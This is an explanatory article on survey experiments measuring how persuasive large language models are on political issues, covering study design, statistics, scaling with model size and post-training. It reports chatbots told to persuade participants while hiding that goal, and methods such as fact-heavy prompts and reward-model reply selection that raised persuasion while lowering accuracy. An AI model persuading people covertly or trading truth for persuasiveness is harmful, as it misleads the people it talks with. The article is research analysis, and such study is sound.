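# What survey experiments can and cannot show about AI persuasiveness

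## How do experiments measure the persuasiveness of an AI?

AI persuasion is the attempt to change people's opinions or behaviour with text written by a large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. These models learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then write an essay or hold a conversation. Most of what researchers know about how well the models persuade people on political questions comes from survey experiments. Researchers recruit people online, randomly assign some of them to encounter a persuasive AI, and compare the opinions that the two groups report afterwards.

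This work has produced two influential findings. The first is that larger models persuade somewhat more than smaller ones, but each further gain requires multiplying the model's size. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) reported these shrinking returns for short written messages, and *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) found gains from size in live conversations too. The second finding is that the methods that make a model more persuasive tend to make it less accurate (the persuasion–accuracy trade-off). The 2025 paper also checked the models' claims for accuracy.

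### One participant, from sign-up to debrief

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested on 1,500 UK adults whether a warning label makes a chatbot less persuasive. It reused the procedure of the *Science* experiments, so its questionnaire is a useful example.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the 1,500 people on the receiving end of persuasion came from Prolific, a website where people take academic surveys for money. They earned about £12 an hour. To show that they were paying attention, they first wrote a few sentences about the one thing they would change in the world, and a language model graded each answer as coherent or not. That screen removed 56 people, and another 53 had to leave because they failed both attention checks.

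Next, the survey software randomly picks one of 60 policy proposals, and the participant rates it on three sliders from 0 to 100. On one, she says whether she opposes or supports the policy. On the other two, she says how far she agrees that it "would be a bad idea" and that it "would have good consequences". The researchers subtract the bad-idea answer from 100, so that a high number always means support, and average the three answers. If she puts 40 for support, 55 for bad idea (which becomes 45) and 50 for good consequences, her first rating is 45.

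The experiment also randomly assigns her to a group. If her group talks to the AI, a chat window opens. The model is instructed to persuade her to support the policy, to strengthen her support if she already agrees, and not to reveal this goal. (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed one group these instructions before the chat because they were testing the effect of disclosure.) She must complete two rounds of chat and can continue for up to six, or up to ten in the *Science* experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the *Science* conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, even though participants weren't paid more for staying longer.

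Some experiments use a dialogue, a text conversation of several turns in which the persuader responds to the participant. Other experiments use a static message, a single text that the participant reads but cannot answer. In a 2024 study, Hackenburg and colleagues had each of 24 models write three messages of about 200 words on each of ten US policy issues, 720 messages in all. Each participant in the AI group read one.

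After the chat, she gives her second rating on the same three sliders. She answers some more questions, and then the researchers debrief her by explaining the different groups and telling her that the chatbot had instructions to persuade her.

### Why chance has to fill the groups

Suppose her rating rises from 45 to 56. The chatbot may not have caused the whole 11-point increase. Some of it could come from reading the proposal a second time, from thinking for ten minutes about a policy she had never considered, or from dragging the slider carelessly the first time. The researchers cannot observe the rating she would have given without the chatbot, so they also collect ratings from a control group of people who never talk to it.

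Experiments assign participants to groups at random so that the people who don't talk to the AI resemble those who do. If participants could choose, those who picked a political chat would probably be more curious about politics, or less sure of their views, than those who declined. The gap between the groups would then reflect both the AI's influence and that existing difference. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in every trait, including those nobody thought to measure, but some chance differences remain. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's three groups, the first ratings averaged 51.3, 49.6 and 49.3 before anyone had talked to the chatbot.

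Participants who drop out after random assignment can bias the results. If a bad chatbot annoys sceptics into leaving, the people who remain will look persuaded even if nobody changed their mind. In the static-message study, only 0.52% of participants left after assignment, but the share reached 2.17% for the smallest model, Pythia-70M, whose messages were often incoherent. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 3.5% and 5% of participants in their experiments comparing AI with expert humans, and dropout differed between groups in two of the four experiments. The main result held when they recalculated it under worst-case assumptions about who had left (a method called Lee bounds).

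Random assignment also shows less about dialogues than about static messages. Everyone who gets a given static message reads the same words, but a conversation depends partly on the participant, because a chatbot will reply differently to someone who argues back than to someone who types "ok". According to *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026), randomisation identifies the effect of being assigned to a conversation but not, without further assumptions, the effect of what the conversation contained. An experiment can therefore show that a chatbot persuaded people without showing which of its arguments persuaded them.

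### What the control group does instead

In the static-message study, the control group saw no message and went straight to the questions. In the contest with expert humans, the control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political subject. The neutral subjects in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) were fluoride, recycling, antibiotics and artificial sweeteners. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), the control group debated whether cats or dogs are better, with the same model, interface and length of chat as the treated group.

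If the control group sees nothing, the measured effect includes everything that comes with talking to the AI, such as the time spent, the novelty and any goodwill from a pleasant chat. A control group that has a neutral conversation gets those things too, so the difference between the groups is closer to the effect of the persuasion itself. This matters most when the issue is AI, because a few minutes with any chatbot could plausibly shift people's opinions of how chatbots should behave. Half of the twelve topics in *DeliberationBench* (2026), a study of how models influence people's views on policy proposals, concerned the way chatbots interact with people, and its control group talked with the chatbot about travel. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used a halfway option, showing the control group a video on an unrelated topic, which fills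 the time without involving a chatbot.

The better control depends on the question. A campaign deciding whether to contact voters by chatbot at all would want a comparison with no contact, while someone who wants to know whether the model's arguments work needs a comparison with a neutral chat. "Control" also means different things in different studies. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's control group talked with the same persuasive chatbot as everyone else, but without a label. The study had no group without persuasion whose change could be subtracted, so the rise in the control group's ratings is a raw before-and-after change.

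### From two averages to an effect

In a hypothetical experiment, a thousand people talk with a persuasive model and another thousand, the control group, have a neutral chat. Both groups start with an average rating of 50. At the second rating, the control group averages 52 and the treated group averages 61.

The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' averages after treatment, which here is 61 − 52 = 9 percentage points (pp), where one point is one step on the 0–100 scale. The treated group rose by 11 points, but the control group rose by 2 without any persuasion, so the effect excludes those 2 points. An effect of 9 pp could come from everyone moving 9 points or from a tenth of people moving 90 points, so it doesn't mean that 9% of people changed sides.

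How much of the 9 could be luck depends on how much people differ from one another. The usual measure is the standard deviation (SD), roughly the typical distance between one person's rating and the average. An SD of 25 is realistic: Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found 25.7 before the chat and 27.1 after it. For two groups of *n* people each, the 95% margin on the difference is

1.96 × SD × √(2/*n*)

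which for an SD of 25 and 1,000 people per group comes to about 2.2 pp. The result is 9 give or take 2.2, and a range of this kind would catch the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the experiment. Nobody would doubt that this model persuades.

Comparing models is harder because the gaps are smaller. Suppose a larger model, also tested with 1,000 people, has an effect of 10.5 pp. The gap between the two models is 1.5 pp, and its margin of error is again 2.2 pp, so the larger model could be anywhere from 0.7 pp less persuasive to 3.7 pp more persuasive. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so halving it requires four times as many people.

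The first rating is a cheaper remedy. Much of the spread in the final ratings is there before anybody meets a persuader, since people who disliked the policy at the start mostly still dislike it at the end. Researchers therefore fit an equation like this one:

second rating = *a* + *b* × treated + *c* × first rating + leftover

Here "treated" is 1 for people who met the persuader and 0 for the control group. *b* is the persuasive effect among people with the same starting point, and only the variation that starting points don't explain counts towards the margin. If the adjustment cuts the unexplained SD from 25 to 15, the margin falls from 2.2 to 1.3 pp, about as much as if the sample had nearly tripled. The adjustment also corrects for chance differences between the groups' starting points, like the two-point gap in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

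An SD of 15 is somewhat optimistic, because it requires the first rating to explain 64% of the variance in the second. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr assumed 45% when they planned their sample, which would give an SD of 18.5 and a margin of 1.6 pp.

Even with the better figure, a gap of 1.5 percentage points between two models barely exceeds its margin of error, and measuring it to within half a point would take about 6,900 people per model. The studies are therefore large (25,982 people for 24 models in the static-message study and 76,977 for 19 models in the *Science* experiments), but they still rely more on a trend line fitted across all the models than on comparisons between any two. Judging by the assignment probabilities, each of the 14 smallest models in the static-message study had only about 350 readers.

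Asking people twice might hide some of a message's effect, because somebody who has just answered 45 may feel that she ought to stay near 45. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, found in six studies that designs with repeated ratings tend to give the same results as designs with one, with much better precision. A re-test on 13,163 US adults, *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, found that effects shrink slightly, though too little to outweigh the gain in precision for most purposes. A repeated question could also have the opposite effect, by tipping people off about what the researchers hope to see. This is called a demand effect, and adjusting for the first rating does not remove it. In the static-message study, participants rated the issue only once, after the message,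 and the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and political knowledge instead of a first rating. Those are presumably weaker guides to somebody's view of, say, veterans' healthcare than her earlier answer would be.

### What "larger" means

A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The open models in the static-message study ranged from 70 million to 72 billion parameters, and the sizes of its two commercial models were unknown.

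Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns to predict text. It grows with the number of parameters and the amount of text. The figures that Hackenburg and colleagues list for open models in the *Science* experiments match a rule of six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word). For the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, that comes to about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

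Pretraining alone produces a model that continues text but doesn't reliably do what people ask. Post-training then shapes how the model responds, for example by training it to imitate good answers or rewarding replies that score well. This makes the effect of model size hard to isolate, since a company's biggest model may also have had its most elaborate post-training. Each team therefore gave its open models the same post-training, using 10,000 examples in the static-message study and 100,000 in the *Science* experiments. They couldn't do this for commercial models, which the companies had already post-trained in their own ways.

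A scaling curve is the fitted relation between a model's size or training compute and its persuasive effect. Both teams fitted a logarithmic one, in which every multiplication of size adds the same number of points:

effect = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(compute)

If *b* were 1.5 (an invented value) and a model with 10²⁴ operations had an effect of 9 pp, a model with 10²⁵ would have an effect of 10.5 pp and one with 10²⁶ an effect of 12 pp. Each further 1.5 pp takes ten times as much additional compute as the one before. This looks like a straight line on a chart whose compute axis counts in powers of ten. On an ordinary axis, it looks like a steep climb that nearly levels off. A logarithmic curve has no ceiling, although the levelling off is easy to mistake for one.

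The slopes from the two studies also aren't directly comparable. The static-message study used the natural logarithm of parameters, where one unit is about a 2.7-fold increase in parameters, while the *Science* experiments used the base-10 logarithm of compute, where one unit is a tenfold increase in compute.

### Five choices behind the numbers

Random assignment and a large sample make the 9 pp result trustworthy for one group of people doing one task. Whether the two findings generalize depends on five design choices. Researchers decide whether the AI delivers a single message or holds a conversation. They measure attitudes by asking people to report them on a slider minutes after the persuasion. They also pick the issues, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr deliberately picked ones on which people's attitudes had already been shown to shift. Researchers who compare AI with humans choose the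 humans, who might be survey-takers paid by the hour or champion debaters. Finally, samples differ in how many people already agree with the stance, which matters because someone who starts at 95 out of 100 can move only five points closer to it.

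## How does persuasiveness change with model size, and how firm is the curve?

Two teams with overlapping members have fitted scaling curves for AI persuasion, and both found that larger models were more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues described "sharply diminishing returns" for static messages. That phrase makes the curves sound more different than they are, partly because the static-message study and the *Science* experiments measure size in different units.

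### Single messages from 24 models

The static-message study covered 22 open models from five families (Pythia, Qwen-1.5, Llama-2, Yi and Falcon) and two commercial models, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude-3-Opus. A family is a set of models that one developer releases in several sizes. These models usually share a design and are trained on similar text, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of size than comparing models from different developers. The prompts did not suggest any particular tactic. The participants were US adults who took part in April and May 2024.

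Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of each message, then fitted a line relating those effects to the natural logarithm of the model's parameter count. People who read a message from a model of average size ended up 5.77 percentage points closer to its position than the control group (95% interval 4.07 to 7.48). Each 2.7-fold increase in parameters, which is one unit on the logarithmic scale, added 1.26 points (0.65 to 1.87). Doubling the parameters therefore adds about 0.87 points, whether the model starts with 1 billion or 100 billion. The fitted line implies diminishing returns only in that each doubling takes more parameters than the last.

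Several checks supported the linear fit. Adding terms for curvature did not improve it significantly, and the result held when the researchers accounted for differences between model families.

They also concluded that the best models of 2024 were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. This doesn't fit the line well, because the line rises by 4.7 pp between 7 billion parameters and 300 billion, the size the researchers assumed for each commercial model. Neither commercial model was significantly more persuasive than the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen1.5. That smaller model had only about 350 readers, so the comparison has a margin of error of roughly 3 pp (assuming an SD of 25). A true gap of 2 pp could easily go unnoticed, but a gap of 4.7 pp would probably show up.

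Returns may shrink faster among the largest models than the line predicts, or the companies' own post-training may have made their models less persuasive. The researchers thought the second explanation unlikely, since both models readily wrote the political messages.

### Conversations with 17 models

The *Science* experiments used dialogues with UK participants. The total of 76,977 participants is the sum across three studies. Many people took part in more than one, and Hackenburg and colleagues counted 42,357 different Prolific accounts. For the scaling curve, they used only the 17 models that had not been trained specifically to persuade. These range from Qwen1.5-0.5B, trained with 7.2 × 10²¹ operations, to Grok-3, trained with an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶, about 64,000 times as many.

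Across all 17 models, each tenfold increase in compute was associated with an increase in persuasiveness of 1.59 percentage points (pp) (1.07 to 2.13). Weighting the participants to match the UK census made no real difference. The increase was 1.83 pp (1.42 to 2.25) for the ten open models, which the researchers post-trained in the same way, and 0.32 pp (−1.18 to 1.85) for the seven models post-trained by companies.

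The estimate of 0.32 is imprecise. Its interval includes zero and, at its upper end, just includes the slope for the open models. In a direct test, the two slopes differed by 1.39 pp, with an interval from 0.11 to 2.72, so they probably do differ, though the difference could be tiny. The researchers say they can't separate the effect of size from that of post-training among these seven models.

This table shows some of the results that Hackenburg and colleagues report. The last four rows come from a later study that covered different issues, so small gaps between those rows and the others mean little.

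| Model | Post-training by | Training compute (operations) | Persuasive effect (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | researchers | 7.2 × 10²¹ | 1.24 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | researchers | 1.7 × 10²³ | 5.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | researchers | 7.2 × 10²³ | 5.24 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | researchers | 7.7 × 10²³ | 7.35 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | researchers | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.26 |
| Qwen1.5-72B-chat | developer | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 8.68 |
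| Llama 3 70B | researchers | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.95 |
| Llama 3 405B | researchers | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 8.70 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | developer | 3.8 × 10²⁵ (estimate) | 8.62 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | developer | 3.8 × 10²⁵ (estimate) | 11.76 |
| GPT-4.5 | developer | 2.1 × 10²⁶ (estimate) | 10.51 |
| Grok-3 | developer | 4.6 × 10²⁶ (estimate) | 9.05 |

Among the open models, the gain from each tenfold increase in compute seems to shrink as models get larger. Going from Qwen1.5-0.5B to Qwen1.5-7B takes 23 times the compute and adds 4.2 pp, or about 3.1 pp per tenfold increase. Going from Qwen1.5-7B to Llama 3 405B takes 217 times the compute and adds 3.3 pp, or about 1.4 pp per tenfold increase.

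The researchers tested for a bend by leaving out each estimate in turn and checking whether a straight line or a flexible curve predicted it better from the rest. For the open models, the flexible curve did somewhat better, by about 1.9 standard errors, which they considered too little to abandon the straight line. That rule is reasonable, but with only twelve estimates for these models (two of the ten appeared in two studies), a modest bend would be hard to detect. If there is a bend, the straight line overstates the gain from the next tenfold increase.

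### Putting the slopes in the same units

The static slope of 1.26 pp is per unit of natural logarithm. A tenfold increase is 2.303 of those units (the natural logarithm of 10), so the slope per tenfold increase in parameters is

1.26 × 2.303 ≈ 2.9 pp

with an interval from about 1.5 to 4.3. So the curve with the "sharply diminishing returns" is no flatter than the dialogue curve, which rises by 1.59 or 1.83 pp per tenfold increase in compute. If anything, it's steeper.

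Parameters and compute aren't interchangeable, though, because compute also depends on the amount of training text. If the amount of text stays the same, ten times the parameters means ten times the compute, and the static slope remains 2.9 pp per tenfold increase in compute. If the developer increases the text in proportion to the parameters, ten times the parameters means a hundred times the compute, and the slope falls to 1.45 pp. Actual training falls somewhere between these two cases, and the dialogue slopes are between 1.45 and 2.9 pp.

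It also isn't clear whether parameter count or training compute predicts persuasiveness better. Llama 3 8B and Qwen1.5-32B had almost the same compute, because the Llama model was trained on far more text. The Qwen model, with four times the parameters, was 2.1 pp more persuasive, which favours parameter count. But Llama 3 70B was 1.7 pp more persuasive than Qwen1.5-72B, which is about the same size and had a fifth of the compute. Both gaps are small enough that chance could account for much of them. In the static-message study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of parameters predicted persuasiveness much better than the amount of training text did.

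The two curves also cover different ranges of models. The static curve starts at Pythia-70M, so it includes the improvement from gibberish to competent prose, while the dialogue curve starts with a model seven times larger. At the low end of the dialogue curve, the slope is about 3.1 pp per tenfold increase, close to the static figure. This suggests that the static curve may look steeper mainly because it includes weaker models.

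The studies also took place in different countries and used different issues, and the slope varies from issue to issue. Most of the dialogue prompts told the model to use a particular strategy, such as storytelling or presenting facts, while the static prompts simply asked for a persuasive text. Because of these differences, nobody can say how much of the gap between 2.9 and 1.59 comes from the format. The slopes therefore don't support Hackenburg and colleagues' suggestion in the *Science* paper that conversation "could enjoy greater returns to scale than static messages", though it may still be true.

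### Is there a ceiling?

The static-message study also predicts a ceiling for persuasion, but it bases this on an attempt to explain why the larger models wrote more persuasive messages, not on the fitted curve.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured each message's length, variety of vocabulary, readability, and shares of moral and emotional words. None of these reliably predicted how persuasive a model was, but a much cruder score, which they called task completion, did. It gave each message one point for mostly correct spelling and grammar, one for staying on the topic, and one for arguing the side that the prompt had asked for. Two authors scored 200 messages by hand and agreed on 96.8% of the judgements. GPT-4 matched the human scores 96% of the time and then scored the full set.

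Models that averaged two points or fewer on task completion had no estimated persuasive effect. The effect rose steeply between 2.5 and 3 points. Larger models scored higher, and both commercial models had perfect scores. The researchers then refitted the scaling curve with task completion included, which tests whether a larger model still persuades more than a smaller one with the same score. The slope shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant.

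The preprint infers from this that larger models are more persuasive because they write more coherently and stick to the assignment better. The best models already do both perfectly, so making them larger should add little. The preprint predicts an "imminent ceiling" of around 12 percentage points for static messages.

In the same preprint, the researchers caution that this explanation is tentative. They didn't randomly assign models a size or a task-completion score, so some third property could drive both the score and the persuasion. General skill with language is an obvious candidate. A model with more of it will stay on topic more often and probably also find better arguments, so adjusting for the score also removes part of the effect of better arguments. The researchers also hadn't planned the analysis in advance. The journal version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing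 returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), is more cautious. It calls task completion a "potential mediator" and says that larger models "may not much increase" the persuasiveness of static messages.

Another problem with using this score to predict the future is that it stops at three points, which a dull but competent essay gets as easily as a brilliant one. Once models reach the maximum, the score can't show whether the larger ones argue better, which is what a forecast about larger models depends on. The loss of statistical significance doesn't settle that question either. There were 24 models, and many of the small ones failed the basic task, so the data held limited information about the effect of size among the competent ones.

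The *Science* experiments offer a partial test. In dialogues, persuasiveness does not appear to level off at basic competence. Both versions of GPT-4o in the table can surely write grammatical English about the assigned issue, yet one was about 3 pp more persuasive than the other. For static messages, the prediction has held up so far, but on limited evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues also had GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 write single messages, which had effects of 6.1 and 6.9 pp. The 0.8 pp difference is small given that GPT-4.5 had more than five times the compute by their estimates. But the messages came from different studies with different issues, and the margin of error for GPT-4o alone is 1.1 pp.

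### The horizontal axis

A scaling curve depends on accurate model sizes, but the sizes of commercial models are guesses. In the static-message study, Hackenburg and colleagues deliberately assumed a low figure of 300 billion parameters each for GPT-4-Turbo and Claude-3-Opus, which unconfirmed reports put at over a trillion. The sizes of the other 22 of the 24 models are known, and repeating the analysis with values up to and beyond a trillion for these two gave similar results, so this curve doesn't depend much on the guess.

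Errors in estimated compute matter more for the dialogue curve, since five of its seven developer-trained models have only estimated figures. For GPT-4o, the main table in the *Science* paper uses 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, an estimate from the research group Epoch AI, while a table in the supplement gives 1.5 × 10²⁶, four times as much. At 1.59 pp per tenfold increase in compute, a fourfold difference corresponds to almost one percentage point. For GPT-4.5, Hackenburg and colleagues multiplied Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 by ten, based on a suggestion from industry insiders that GPT-4.5 took ten times as much compute.

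Errors like these can distort the slope. If some guesses are too high and others too low, they scatter the models horizontally and tend to flatten the line, which could partly explain why the developer-trained models show so little gain from size. If the guesses are mostly too high, the commercial models are smaller than plotted, and the true line through all 17 models is probably steeper than the published one.

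There is now some evidence that outsiders guess too high, at least for one company. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Neither persuasion study included those models, so the disclosure doesn't correct any point on either curve, but it does show how far off the usual method of estimating can be.

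Even perfect compute figures would miss improvements in training methods, which get more out of the same compute. Two models trained with 10²⁵ operations, three years apart, may differ greatly in persuasiveness. An alternative is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Loss reflects better methods as well as more compute, and developers can measure it directly. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the company's latest models in November 2026.

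But loss also doesn't reflect what happens after pretraining. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, gives a loss of about 0.904 for both GPT-4o and o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. On an index of general capability, however, GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores 137, below o1.

Total compute is also a poor measure of reasoning training. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, the reasoning training for o1 probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. Adding it to the total would barely move the model along the axis of a scaling chart. The *Science* curve counts only pretraining compute, so reasoning training would not change the model's position on that axis at all.

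### Same size, different post-training

The best-known example of post-training affecting persuasion is a pair of GPT-4o versions that OpenAI released about eight months apart. Hackenburg and colleagues treat them as the same size, differing only in post-training. The newer version was 3.50 pp more persuasive (2.91 to 4.09). The fitted line predicts a gain of 1.59 pp from a model with ten times the compute of the current frontier, and 3.19 pp from one with a hundred times as much. The researchers conclude that better post-training is more likely than larger models to make AI more persuasive.

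The 3.50 pp gap between the two versions of GPT-4o is an average over all the conversations in that study, including those in which the researchers had added their own tool for choosing persuasive replies. The scaling curve leaves those conversations out. Without them, the gap is 3.15 pp (2.32 to 3.99), slightly less than the 3.19 pp predicted for a hundredfold increase in compute. That prediction is uncertain too, since doubling both ends of the slope's interval gives a range of 2.1 to 4.3 pp. It's safer to say that the update to GPT-4o was worth about as much as a hundredfold increase in compute. Even that assumes that the two versions share the same pretraining, which OpenAI's secrecy makes hard to check.

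Qwen1.5-72B and Qwen1.5-72B-chat offer a cleaner comparison in the table because they have the same published size and the same pretraining compute. The researchers post-trained the first, and the developer, Alibaba, post-trained the second. Alibaba's version was 2.4 pp more persuasive. On the slope for open models, a gain that large would take about 20 times the compute.

However, in a pilot with 2,325 people before the static-message study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that Meta's own post-trained version of Llama-2-7B was no more persuasive than versions they had trained on just 10,000 examples. The pilot was too small to rule out a modest difference, and post-training may make less difference to a 200-word message than to a conversation.

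The *Science* experiments also tested post-training aimed at persuasion. In one method, the model writes at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations to predict changes in attitude, picks the one to send. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B from 5.9 to 9.0 pp. The 405-billion-parameter version, which used about 50 times as much compute, reached only 7.6 pp without the method.

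The researchers infer that people with limited resources could build highly persuasive AI this way. That conclusion is somewhat too strong for this experiment, because a fine-tuned GPT-4o, a large commercial model, chose among the small model's replies at every turn. A fairer test of what such people could build would use a small model both to write the replies and to choose among them.

Training a model to imitate successful conversations added much less, 0.26 pp, which could be due to chance. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had more success with imitation in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*. They kept the size fixed at 8 billion parameters and found that training on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the same model before that step. In their experiment, GPT-4's texts did no better than neutral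 ones. Their sample was much smaller (835 people), and participants read texts instead of having conversations, so the two imitation results don't necessarily conflict.

Any curve that includes commercial models is hard to interpret because post-training can exaggerate or hide the benefit of size. If a company released a huge model with relatively light post-training, size would look less important than it is. GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 might be examples, since both are estimated to be larger than GPT-4o but were less persuasive than its newer version. The slope for the open models avoids this problem, but it only describes models with simple post-training that hardly anyone would use for a real campaign.

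### Models since 2025

Neither curve includes models released after early 2025, and there doesn't seem to be a published scaling estimate for newer ones. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* ranks seven models from 2025, with Claude models at the top, but doesn't relate the ranking to size or compute. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant differences between the GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 generations, but it compared them using only twelve estimates from experiments with different designs, so it could easily have missed a real improvement.

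The *Science* curve doesn't extend well to current models, given what Anthropic has disclosed about compute. A frontier Claude model from 2026 trained with 10²⁶ operations would have used less compute than the chart shows for GPT-4.5, which dates from early 2025. Read literally, the fitted line therefore predicts that the Claude model would be about half a percentage point less persuasive. Testing this would require running both models in the same experiment.

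## Does more persuasive AI say more false things?

Several methods that made models more persuasive without making them larger also made them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues found this in the *Science* experiments by checking the factual claims in more than 91,000 persuasive conversations. The pattern is clear for some of the models they tested, but their data contain exceptions, and results from 2026 add more.

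### Checking 466,769 claims

GPT-4o first listed the fact-checkable claims in each of the 668,823 messages that the models had sent. "Nurses' pay has fallen since 2010" would count, but "we owe our nurses better" would not. It found 466,769 claims, about 0.7 per message. A persuader's information density is the number of fact-checkable claims it makes in one conversation.

A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated every claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), with a short justification and links to its sources. The average score was 77. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% of the claims did. To compare models or prompts, they calculated an accuracy rate by averaging the share of accurate claims in each conversation, leaving out conversations without any claims.

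These studies count a claim as "inaccurate" if it scores 50 or lower, so a score of 50 is treated the same as 0, and 51 the same as 100. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran the same two-step check on the chatbot in their experiment on warning labels. Of 12,681 claims, 545 failed, and 284 of those scored exactly 50. Only 12 scored between 21 and 49. If a score of 50 counted as a pass, the failure rate would drop from 4.3% to 2.1%. A claim might score 50 because it is half right or because the search found no evidence either way, so an "inaccurate" claim is not necessarily false.

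Hackenburg and colleagues repeated their main comparisons using the average score instead of the pass rate and reached the same conclusions. For example, the newer GPT-4o's pass rate was 12.5 percentage points lower than the older version's, and its average score was 10.4 points lower.

The researchers also tested the model they used to check claims. Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 messages and scored their accuracy, and the researchers compared the average of their answers with the model's. The correlation was 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy, where 1 would mean that the two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly. The fact-checkers agreed with each other less, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.67. On accuracy, the model agreed with each fact-checker at least as well as they agreed with each other.

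That's a good result, but it probably overstates somewhat how well the checker works. The researchers picked messages whose accuracy was spread evenly from 0 to 100, whereas most claims in ordinary conversations score high. It's easier to tell a very accurate message from a very inaccurate one than to rank messages that are all fairly accurate. The correlation also doesn't measure whether the model is too strict overall. Subtracting ten points from every score the model gave would leave the correlation unchanged, but more claims would fail. All 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, while the biggest drops in accuracy occurred in other models.

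The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing conditions than for estimating how often AI is wrong. But GPT-4.5's accuracy rate rose from 69.7% in the second of the three *Science* studies to 81.0% in the third, and the older GPT-4o's rose from 79.7% to 88.8%. Whatever the cause, these changes are about as large as some of the differences between models, so it's safest to compare models only within one study.

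### More claims, more persuasion, less accuracy

In each persuasive conversation, the model received one of eight prompts, chosen at random. The basic prompt only told it to be as persuasive as it could. The others added a strategy, such as telling stories or appealing to the participant's moral values. The most persuasive was the information prompt, which told the model to rely on facts and evidence. Its effect was 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. The next-best prompt was only 1.4 points above the basic one, and some were below it.

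The information prompt also produced the most claims. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 pp more persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). Since a prompt changes more about a conversation than its number of claims, this doesn't prove that each claim adds 0.30 pp. To rule out the possibility that GPT-4o simply found more claims in certain styles of writing, the researchers replaced its count with participants' ratings of how much they had learned, and the pattern was the same.

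The information prompt lowered accuracy. With it, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts, and its accuracy rate fell from 78% to 62%. The table shows how the information prompt changed accuracy and persuasion for each of the four models in the third study, compared with the other prompts. The changes in accuracy are percentage-point differences between two accuracy rates, and the changes in persuasion are in pp on the attitude scale.

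| Model | Claims per conversation | Accuracy rate | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | +7.9 | −5 | +1.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | +14.0 | −10 | +5.0 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | more than +15 | −16 | +3.6 |
| Grok-3 | +22.2 | −28 | +2.8 |

All four models became more persuasive and less accurate. The models that added more claims generally lost more accuracy, but the gains in persuasion followed a different order and were not proportional to the losses in accuracy. Grok-3 lost more than five times as much accuracy as the older GPT-4o, but its gain in persuasion was only about 1 pp larger, a difference that could easily be chance.

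Reward-model selection, in which a second model picks the reply it predicts will be most persuasive, reduced accuracy less. It made the two Llama models 2.32 percentage points more persuasive and lowered their accuracy rate by 2.22 points, while adding about one claim per conversation. The second model had learned only to predict changes in attitude, so a true reply had no advantage over an equally persuasive false one.

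The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was also less accurate than the August 2024 version, by 12.5 percentage points, and more persuasive, by 3.50 points. This comparison is the hardest to interpret, because OpenAI hasn't published what it changed in post-training. One change could have caused both differences, or two unrelated changes could have.

### Where the pattern breaks

Persuasion does not always come at the expense of accuracy. Larger models are more persuasive, yet among the open models that the researchers had post-trained in the same way, each tenfold increase in training compute raised the accuracy rate by 5.0 percentage points (2.3 to 7.8).

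Most of that improvement came among the smaller models, though. In the first study, the accuracy rate rose from 40% for Qwen1.5-0.5B to 71% for Qwen1.5-14B. Llama 3 405B, with more than 100 times the compute of Qwen1.5-14B, reached only 74%. Persuasiveness still grew between those two models, from 4.9 to 8.7 pp. Among the larger open models, then, greater size made models more persuasive but only slightly more accurate.

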